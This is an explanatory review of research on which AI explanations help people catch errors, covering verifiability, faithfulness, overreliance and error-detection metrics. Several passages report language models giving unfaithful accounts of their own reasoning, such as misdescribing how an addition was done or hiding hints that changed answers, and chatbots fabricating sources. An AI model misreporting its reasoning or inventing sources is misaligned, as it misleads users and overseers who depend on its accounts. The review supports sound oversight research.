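# Checkable Evidence and Stated Reasons: Which AI Explanations Help People Catch Errors

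## Two kinds of explanation and how to tell them apart

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a judge sees a predicted risk of reoffending, and a newsroom fact-checker gets a verdict of "false" on a politician's claim. Many such systems also offer an explanation. An evidence-bearing explanation includes evidence about whether the answer is right that the user can check without trusting the system. A rationale-only explanation gives reasons for the answer but nothing to check them against.

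*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In its experiments, 1,626 people judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Researchers had hoped that explanations of any sort would help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The paper gives the example of a person becoming sceptical of a suggestion because its explanation makes no sense.

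### What can go wrong, and what success would be

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) write in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is the more common error in experiments. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, but find that researchers still disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance and how to measure it.

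Part of the disagreement is about hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the user had reason to expect the AI to do better than the user alone. The same applies to factual questions. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person, when unsure, to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Overreliance therefore means that a user accepted a wrong answer, which does not always mean that the user was careless.

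Complementary performance means a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. AI help can improve a person's accuracy without meeting this standard. In one earlier study that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Fok and Weld give an imaginary case in which a poor AI still helps a little because its mistakes are easy to spot. A person classifies images correctly 80% of the time and the AI only 10%, but the AI's explanations let the person tell perfectly when it is right. The person accepts those answers and works out the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

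### One recommendation, five explanations

Suppose a fact-checker has to rule on the claim that a town closed half of its public libraries between 2015 and 2020, and an AI system recommends "false". *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up. It showed 208 participants a claim, the AI's verdict and its certainty, an explanation, and two evidence documents they could open. The system could explain its verdict on the libraries in at least five ways.

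| Form | What the fact-checker sees | What the fact-checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | "Some branches closed, but 'half' is an exaggeration that probably counts branches with shorter hours." | Decide whether it sounds reasonable |
| Feature highlighting: marks on the parts of the input that most influenced the output | The words "closed half" shaded in the claim | See which words mattered to the model |
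| Source passage: text from a document that exists independently of the model | From the council's annual report: "The service ran 24 branches in 2015 and 21 in 2020." | Compare three closures out of 24 with "half" |
| Similar past cases | Two earlier claims about closures in the town, both of which human fact-checkers found false | Read the rulings and judge how alike the claims are |
| Counterfactual explanation: a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output | "With 'an eighth' in place of 'half', the verdict would have been 'true'." | Enter the altered claim and see whether the verdict flips |

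### Three tests

*Can the user inspect the material without trusting the model?* The council's report passes if the quotation is real and the fact-checker can find it in the report. If the model made the passage up, it is only a rationale presented as a quotation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) warns that chatbots sometimes supply inaccurate or fabricated sources. The past rulings also pass, because people made them. The written rationale fails because, although its remark about shorter hours may well be true, nothing on the screen would help the fact-checker verify it.

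*Does the material bear on whether the answer is right, and not only on why the model gave it?* The fact-checker can type in "an eighth" and see the verdict flip, which confirms a fact about the system but gives no independent evidence about libraries. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a formal standard for explaining models. The standard requires evidence only about the model's behaviour, and it allows that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world. Shaded words usually fail this test for the same reason. Counterfactuals are less clear-cut. If the verdict flipped when the fact-checker changed only the name of the politician who made the claim, that would be a good reason to doubt the verdict, since the number of libraries does not depend on who is talking about them.

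*Can this user check the material for less effort than solving the task?* Verification cost is the time and effort a user needs to establish whether a recommended answer is right. Checking an answer against the council's two figures takes one subtraction, while checking it against the whole annual report, with no page marked, might take an afternoon. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which explanations saved users almost no effort. Reading an AI's written explanation of a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage, and checking its calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal took about as much as estimating the meal's calories unaided.

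When the evidence is good, people may also ignore the AI. When Warren and colleagues tried out their design on a few volunteers who thought aloud, they noticed that people often read the documents and ignored the verdict and the explanation, because the documents were enough to judge the claim. This was a reasonable way to do the task, but it meant the AI's verdict saved them little work. The researchers then changed the question from "true or false" to "use the AI's prediction or do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

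An explanation that passes all three tests is evidence-bearing. Many explanations pass only in part, so Fok and Weld treat the ability to check an answer as a matter of degree. An explanation can also be more useful for confirming an answer than for refuting it, or the reverse. The council's figures refute "half", but a passage that didn't mention closures would leave the claim open.

The labels "evidence-bearing" and "rationale-only" are descriptive, not standard terms. The literature mostly speaks of "verifiability", "evidence" and "explanations", and it does not use these words uniformly. Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean determining whether a candidate answer is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen at OpenAI, 2024) calls reasoning "legible" if it is clear and easy to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues,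 2026) defines "error verifiability" by whether a model's justification lets the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It compared seven language models on five sets of questions, and the most accurate models tended to score among the worst on this measure, with the losses concentrated on wrong answers. Language models stood in for human readers, after a check against 19 undergraduates, so the comparison is indirect evidence about people.

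Some researchers treat evidence and explanations as separate things. Kim and colleagues count clickable sources as a separate feature of a response, though they concede that sources could be considered part of the explanation. Warren and colleagues treat their documents in much the same way, and remark that research has paid surprisingly little attention to evidence. A finding that "explanations" did not help may therefore apply only to written reasons or highlighted words.

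### Why the form does not settle the matter

Highlighted source passages sometimes count as evidence and sometimes don't, as two examples from Fok and Weld show. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights the sentence in a trusted text that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads the sentence can see that the answer is right. In the second, an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the opening, where the reviewer is stunned by the special effects and finds the theme engaging. But further down, the reviewer complains that the characters never develop, and ends by calling the film terrible.

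Both systems highlight text, but they answer different kinds of questions. A user can check someone's birthplace by reading one sentence from a reliable source. A review's verdict depends on the whole text, including the parts the system didn't highlight, so to find a mistake the user has to read the entire review, as they would have without the system.

Written reasoning can also be either kind of explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model squares the legs and adds them (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and sums the sides to 30 cm. Although the model wrote all of this text and there is no outside document to consult, a reader who knows Pythagoras' theorem can check every line against arithmetic,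 which does not depend on the model.

People can miss an error even when they can check every line. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates, who had studied some university mathematics, on worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. Those who saw plain text found the faulty step only 66.1% of the time. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, but this figure is less informative because nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

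The same kind of text can stop being evidence when the problems are harder. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam and deliberately recruited people who could follow the subject but not verify the solutions. A physicist might be able to check those derivations line by line, but for these participants they were closer to rationale-only explanations.

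### Faithfulness is a separate property

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent, persuasive text may miss the computations that produced the output.

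This gap is common with language models. A model usually gives supporting details for its answer, but Kim and colleagues note that these are reasons why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model produced it. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying.

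Researchers often measure faithfulness by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out a long "reasoning trace" before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A cruder count of keywords found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts, which matters for users who read only the answer.

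*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation is a compressed account that cannot list every influence, so some explanations that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. That is a fair point, but a hint that changed the answer is not a minor influence to leave out.

When a person is deciding whether to accept one answer, it often matters less than one would think whether an explanation is faithful. Barez and colleagues suppose that someone plants a false sum, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, in the triangle question, and that the model copies it without saying so. The derivation would then conceal the cause of the mistake, but anyone who added the three sides would still catch it. Conversely, a printout of the weights in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but Fok and Weld point out that nobody could use it to verify a prediction. They conclude that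 for a single, isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to check the answer, though they grant that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time.

Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful at all. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. The highlights would not be evidence either, because they help only while the pattern holds, and users cannot check whether it does.

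Faithfulness matters more when the reasons themselves have consequences. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot check the prediction when ruling, and a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

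## Why being able to check an answer should help

Recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding one. Fok and Weld theorise from this that an explanation improves AI-advised decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. They admit this may sound self-evident, but most research on explainable AI has tried to show how a model arrives at its outputs, which they think seldom helps a person decide a particular case.

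### Mazes and certificates

The main example is a maze with one entrance and one exit, where an AI gives a yes-or-no answer to whether any path connects the two. If the AI gives only its answer, the person cannot check it without solving the maze, so they must either trust the AI blindly or ignore it. Trusting it blindly gives the AI's accuracy and ignoring it gives the person's, so neither can produce complementary performance.

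Now suppose the AI also draws its path. The person follows the line and checks whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the person knows the exit can be reached without having to trust the AI. If it does, the person solves the maze unaided. The person works hard only on the mazes where the AI's path fails, and the pair can do better than either would alone, even when the AI is less accurate than the person.

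Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science. No known method solves these problems quickly in every case, but anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, called a certificate. One such problem is to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. A network of 20 dots has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but if it has 40 connecting lines, checking one colouring takes only 40 comparisons. Mazes are not NP-complete (a computer solves them easily), so the comparison is only about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one.

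Checking can also be one-sided. A legal path proves that the exit can be reached, but if the AI's path is illegal, there may still be a legal one that it missed. If the AI answers that no path exists, it has no path to show.

A small change to the question can make the same drawing much less useful. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the person must say which has the shortest route. Showing one path to the recommended exit barely helps, because the person still has to search for paths to the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path is the shortest, because a drawn path shows only that a route of that length exists.

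Most explanations in this literature describe the model's process, such as by listing the features that weighed most. Fok and Weld accept that these sometimes expose a fatal flaw. If an AI that looks for lung cancer in CT scans highlights an artefact outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to worry. But Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely works as a routine check. Often the AI makes a bad decision for a credible reason, as with the film review whose opening praise was real, and the explanation gives no sign of the error. At other times the AI is right for the wrong reason. The patient whose scan shows the artefact may still have cancer. A doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of the bad explanation would then reject a correct answer, and a doctor who avoids that mistake still has to read the scan from scratch.

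### How much a check is worth

Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers people can check perfectly. With its help, Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 82%, and Blake, who is only 50% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

Blake gains five points and Avery two because Blake makes more mistakes for the AI to correct. Both use the AI's advice equally well, so Fok and Weld prefer to judge a team by its accuracy rather than by how appropriately the person relied on the AI.

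These calculations assume that the AI is as likely to be right on images the person finds hard as on easy ones. Avery would stay at 80% if the AI were right only on images Avery would have got right anyway, and the team would reach 90% if the AI were right only on images Avery would have got wrong.

Real checks are imperfect, and probabilities show what an imperfect one is worth. The rule for updating a belief is:

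odds that the AI is right, after seeing the explanation = odds before × (chance of such an explanation when the AI is right ÷ chance of it when the AI is wrong)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An AI is right 70% of the time, so the odds before any explanation are 70 to 30, or 2.33. It writes rationales that convince the user in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. A convincing rationale multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, which gives 2.63, or a 72% chance that the AI is right. Another version of the system shows a source passage, which the user finds supportive in 90% of right cases and 20% of wrong ones. A supportive passage multiplies the odds by 4.5 and an unsupportive one by 0.125. Out of 100 answers, the user would see:

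| What the user sees | With a right answer | With a wrong answer | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing rationale | 63 | 24 | 72% |
| Unconvincing rationale | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| Supportive passage | 63 | 6 | 91% |
| Unsupportive passage | 7 | 24 | 23% |

The AI is more likely right than wrong even when its rationale is unconvincing. A user who rejected every answer with an unconvincing rationale would make 69 correct calls out of 100, one fewer than a user who accepted everything. A user who rejected every answer whose passage didn't support it would make 87 correct calls. That user would catch 24 of the 30 errors, an error detection rate of 80%, but would also reject seven right answers.

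The rationale and the passage look equally good when the AI is right, and differ only in how often they look good when it is wrong. A model can write a fluent rationale for almost any answer, but it cannot change what the document says. It can still pick a misleading passage, and if passages seemed supportive in 80% of wrong cases, they would be no more useful than the rationales.

### What checking costs

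The arithmetic above leaves out the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues make that effort central to their account, which they take from behavioural economics. A person who receives an AI's suggestion can do the task alone, verify the suggestion or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. Doing the task or verifying the suggestion takes time and thought, and is worth it only if a right answer matters enough. On this account, overreliance is partly a strategic choice, and an explanation should reduce it when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

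Five studies with 731 online workers tested this. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to pick the true one. The grids were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. After practice rounds with feedback, participants solved 30 mazes without feedback, or 15 if they had the largest mazes. The AI was wrong on six of the 30.

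In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's suggestion alone or the suggestion with the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Without the path, people overrelied on the AI more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or on medium mazes, where they had expected it to help. On hard mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy.

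Another 170 people received the path as written directions ("left, up, right..."). On medium and hard mazes, they overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted line and did no better than people with no explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) attributes this to effort, since checking the directions was as complex as solving the maze. This comparison is the most informative in the five studies because the directions and the line describe the same kind of route and a patient user could check either, so the main difference was the effort that checking took.

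An exploratory study then made errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue once it had crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version, and the colour made the mistake almost impossible to miss. In the fourth study, the 114 participants also overrelied less when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward, worth ten cents on medium mazes, to see the AI's path. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

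Checking the AI's answer was easier in these mazes than in most real tasks. The AI's path was legal when its answer was right and always crossed a wall when it was wrong, so a crossed wall proved the answer wrong. This removed the one-sidedness of Fok and Weld's maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that real systems don't provide such perfect explanations, and that the highlighted words and image patches common elsewhere are much less useful for judging whether an answer is right.

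They had also run two earlier studies that were closer to everyday use. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one, and highlighting marked the AI's answer in the text. No large effect appeared, so the team stopped early and did not report the figures. They later concluded that five paragraphs are too easy to search. At least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other, all working on the five-paragraph version without highlights, wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched. This explanation fits the theory, but the team arrived at it after seeing the result. It also matters for source passages, because Fok and Weld's example of conclusive evidence is a highlighted sentence in a trusted text, and highlighting adds little if the user could have found the sentence in seconds.

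### Demonstrable answers in human groups

Psychologists who study groups had a similar idea decades earlier. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos (1980) called it demonstrability, and Fok and Weld restate their four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
2. The group has enough information to reach a solution within that system.
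3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When all four conditions hold, one correct member can be enough to persuade the group, as Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) found with mathematical problems. Matters of taste or evaluation are at the other end of the range, where a group can reach a consensus but nobody can show that it is correct.

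The third condition depends partly on the listener. Palod and colleagues' participants did not meet it, so even a full derivation could not serve as evidence for them. AI systems usually fail the fourth condition. For example, an AI that has the right answer but only highlights a few words has not demonstrated anything.

The parallel has limits. People in a group can question each other, but most AI explanations are given once, with no chance for follow-up questions, and the user alone makes the final decision. People in groups also have motives besides accuracy. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) re-examined demonstrability in organisations and identified limits to the original idea. Co-author Nate Meikle notes in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022) that someone may want to please the boss more than to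 get the right answer.

### How the theory holds up

Fok and Weld support their case with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each result, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance. They judge that the explanation enabled verification in five cases, and all five show complementary performance. These cases involved trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

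Twenty-one of the other 24 experiments show no complementary performance. The remaining three do, but people in them who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also achieved it, so the explanations may have added nothing. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed their law-school questions and again found complementary performance in every condition.

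The perfect split is weaker support than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations enabled verification. They did not go by the type of explanation alone, since they label four of the five successes "rationale" but also three of the 24 results without verification. The tasks differ as well. Eighteen of those 24 used feature importance, often to predict things like reoffending, income or prices, while all five successes were puzzles or questions with definite answers. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether the explanation or the task made the difference. It is also doubtful that the maze studies belong among the five, because they had no group that worked without the AI throughout. Their accuracy gain is over people who saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation.

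Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory as Fok and Weld state it. They ask how much an explanation could help an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how every piece of information relates to the truth. They prove that an explanation computed only from the input and the model's prediction adds nothing if the reasoner already has both. Such a reasoner could solve a maze, for example, without a line showing the path. These explanations help people because people cannot extract everything from the input. A passage from a document that the user doesn't have could help even an ideal reasoner, because it adds new information.

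Fok and Weld could agree with the argument so far, but Guo and colleagues dispute that verification is the only way an explanation can help. They argue that an explanation can also help people make better use of what they know. For example, a notice that the AI is often wrong can't be used to verify any particular answer, but it may lead an expert to rely more on private knowledge.

They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. When people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points. Random highlights don't help people verify an answer, so explanations can clearly raise accuracy without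 doing so. However, the AI was far better than people at spotting fake reviews, so anything that drew them towards its answers would have helped. The result is consistent with Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance, but it contradicts the broader claim that explanations are useful only if they help people verify.

Later experiments give the theory some support. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with several kinds of AI help. A design that encouraged them to verify the AI's prediction before accepting it outperformed the others, though the encouragement may have mattered as much as the material provided for checking. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows users the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page itself. Users' accuracy in verifying answers rose from 65% to 77%.

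*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) is harder to fit to the theory. In a factory task and a radiology task, some experts saw only an AI's score, and others also saw a heatmap colouring the parts of the image that influenced the score. The heatmaps improved performance, although Fok and Weld class such maps as explanations that don't let people verify an answer. A reasonable defence of the theory is that a coloured patch tells a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then see whether a lesion is there. But if anyone can reclassify an explanation as checkable once it has worked, no result could count against the theory. A fairer test would have people rate how checkable each explanation is before the experiment begins.

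### When no explanation can settle the answer

In some tasks, users have plenty to check but still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervised an AI agent that operates a computer. The display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants missed small errors that had a large impact. Their criteria for a correct result were also subjective and changed as they went along.

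When a prediction is about a person, the available information may not show whether it is correct. Fok and Weld use the example of reoffending. Age may correlate with it, but nobody can tell from a list of facts whether a defendant will reoffend, so even a perfect check of the reasoning leaves the outcome uncertain. Guo and colleagues suggest a way to measure the most that information about each case could help. They take the best performance possible using all of that information and subtract the best performance possible knowing only the overall rate.

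Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 65% of defendants do not reoffend and that the best possible predictions from their files would be right 70% of the time. A judge who always predicted "will not reoffend" would be right 65% of the time, so an explanation drawn from the files could add at most five points. A judge who does worse than 65% could gain more, but would get much of that gain just by learning the overall rate. The limit is higher if the judge knows something the files leave out, just as a doctor may notice things about a patient that the AI has no record of.

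Evidence can still help in such cases by showing that the prediction rests on a false premise. If the AI counts three earlier convictions and the court record lists one, the judge has a good reason to set the prediction aside, even though nobody can yet know what the defendant will do. People disagree about which comments are toxic, so there may be no correct answer to check against, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their account applies to judgments of toxicity.

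## Measuring whether an explanation helps people catch errors

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an explanation. Zhu and colleagues show why with the example of a person who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and so scores 90% but catches no errors. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree with a good AI will raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Overall accuracy is still the most common test, used in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

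Accuracy is more informative when calculated separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, accuracy on the AI's right answers is the share that people accept, and accuracy on its wrong answers is the error detection rate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it matters to separate cases where the advice is right from cases where it is wrong. In its experiment, written explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

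The acceptance rate alone is just as ambiguous. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the user accepts seven of its answers. If the user accepts the seven right answers, all ten final decisions are correct. If the user accepts the three wrong answers and only four of the right ones, just four final decisions are correct.

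### Working out the error detection rate from averages

Many papers report accuracy and acceptance but not the error detection rate. For questions with two possible answers, readers can calculate this rate using the same method as Schoeffer and colleagues. Let *w* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *A* the accuracy of the final decisions and *C* the share of AI answers that users accept. Let *x* be the share of all decisions in which the user rejects a wrong answer.

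- Users are right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so *A* = accepted right answers + *x*.
- They accept some right answers and the errors they miss, so *C* = accepted right answers + (*w* − *x*).
- Subtracting gives *A* − *C* = 2*x* − *w*, and therefore *x* = (*A* − *C* + *w*) / 2.

Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives:

error detection rate = (*A* − *C* + *w*) / 2*w*

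By the same steps, the share of right answers that users accept is (*A* + *C* − *w*) / 2(1 − *w*).

In this invented example, an AI is wrong on 20% of questions, and one group of users also sees a written rationale.

| | Answer only | Answer and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (*A*) | 80% | 81% |
| Acceptance rate (*C*) | 84% | 91% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 25% |

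For the group with the rationale, the calculation is (0.81 − 0.91 + 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.25. Accuracy went up by one percentage point, but users missed 15 of every 20 errors instead of 12.

An error detection rate means little without the overall rejection rate. Someone who rejected 40% of answers at random would catch 40% of the errors but also reject 40% of the right answers. The users who saw only the answer rejected 16% of all answers, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rejecting many answers can also lower accuracy when the AI is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of the answers of a 90% accurate AI must do worse than the AI alone, because only one answer in ten is wrong.

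If a question has more than two possible answers, a user can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. The formula gives only half credit for such a rejection. In Fok and Weld's image example, Blake reaches 55% accuracy with the help of the 10% accurate AI, rejecting all the AI's errors but correcting only half of them. The formula gives (0.55 − 0.10 + 0.90) / 1.80, or 75%, which is halfway between the share of errors Blake rejects (100%) and the share Blake corrects (50%).

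Small inaccuracies also matter more when errors are rare. If 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, a one-point change in reported accuracy changes the result by five points. *w* also has to be the share of answers shown to participants that were wrong, which may differ greatly from the AI's usual error rate.

### What people would have answered without the AI

A user may reject a wrong answer because the explanation exposed it, or because the user already knew better. To separate the two, researchers can ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures for this design:

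- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept good advice, but there was no sign that they helped people spot bad advice.

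An explanation can improve one measure and worsen the other, so reporting only the improvement can make it look like a clear success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only the influential features, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation.

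Both measures leave out the cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the reason: if the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. For two-option questions, the cases divide like this:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Measures that include the case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Relative self-reliance, error detection rate |
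| Wrong | Wrong | Error detection rate |
| Wrong | Right | Relative AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Neither reliance measure, nor the error detection rate |

The shared mistakes in the second row can make relative self-reliance much higher than the error detection rate. Suppose an AI is wrong ten times. The user's first answer is right on six of those questions, and the user keeps it on five. On the other four, the user makes the same mistake as the AI and doesn't change the answer. Relative self-reliance is five out of six, or 83%, but the error detection rate is only 50%. Evidence could help most with those four shared mistakes, because the user has no other sign that the answer is wrong. The error detection rate is therefore the better main measure here, and the two reliance measures help explain it.

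Asking people for a first answer may also change how they behave. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick to their first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included this step, so their participants may have resisted wrong advice more than people would in ordinary use.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

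All the measures so far depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether users had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would.

How well a person and an AI can do together depends on what the person knows. If the person knows only how accurate each has been in the past, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate one, so together they can never do better than that one alone. A person who knows something about the particular case can do better. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where it often fails. The AI's answer can also be informative. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a user can accept its alarms and examine only the cases it clears.

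*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* calculates whether following the human or the AI would score better on average, given each combination of information available in an experiment. Researchers can then compare participants' choices with the best policy.

Hindsight matters less when an experiment compares two explanations of the same AI answers, because both groups face the same lucky and unlucky cases. But a high error detection rate may not be worth the effort of checking. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time, a user would have to check about 100,000 answers to find one mistake.

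### A score that gives errors equal weight

Zhu and colleagues designed a score on which blind acceptance does no better than guessing. A rater judges whether an AI's answer is correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the model's written justification as well. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The balanced verifiability score is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged over the four groups. A perfect score is 1, and a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 because they are right in two groups and wrong in the other two.

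These are the results for two models on grade-school maths problems:

| Answer, and verdict without the justification | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rater missed the error | 46.9% | 7.3% |
| Wrong answer, rater caught the error | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| Right answer, rater doubted it | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| Right answer, rater accepted it | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Balanced verifiability score | 0.760 | 0.569 |
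| Model's own accuracy | 75.4% | 95.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 solved far more problems than the much smaller OLMo2-7B, but raters seldom recognised DeepSeek-V3's mistakes. Once they saw the justification, they accepted about three quarters of the errors they had caught from the answer alone.

The full comparison tested the seven models on two sets of maths problems, two sets of academic questions across many subjects, and one set of questions that tend to draw confident but false answers. More accurate models tended to score worse, but there were exceptions. On competition maths, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest verifiability score of the seven, 0.833, with 90.3% accuracy. The scores of the most accurate models are also uncertain because those models made so few mistakes. A model with 95.9% accuracy gets only about eight of 200 questions wrong, and those eight are split between two of the four groups.

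Zhu and colleagues scored two models at four points during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy rose sharply, in one case from 32.4% to 88.2%. The verifiability score also rose between the raw and finished versions in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.13, mostly in the first step of post-training, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability did not improve consistently. Almost all of the gain came from right answers, which became easier to confirm. On wrong answers, the average score rose slightly in five combinations and fell in three, so errors remained about as hard to catch.

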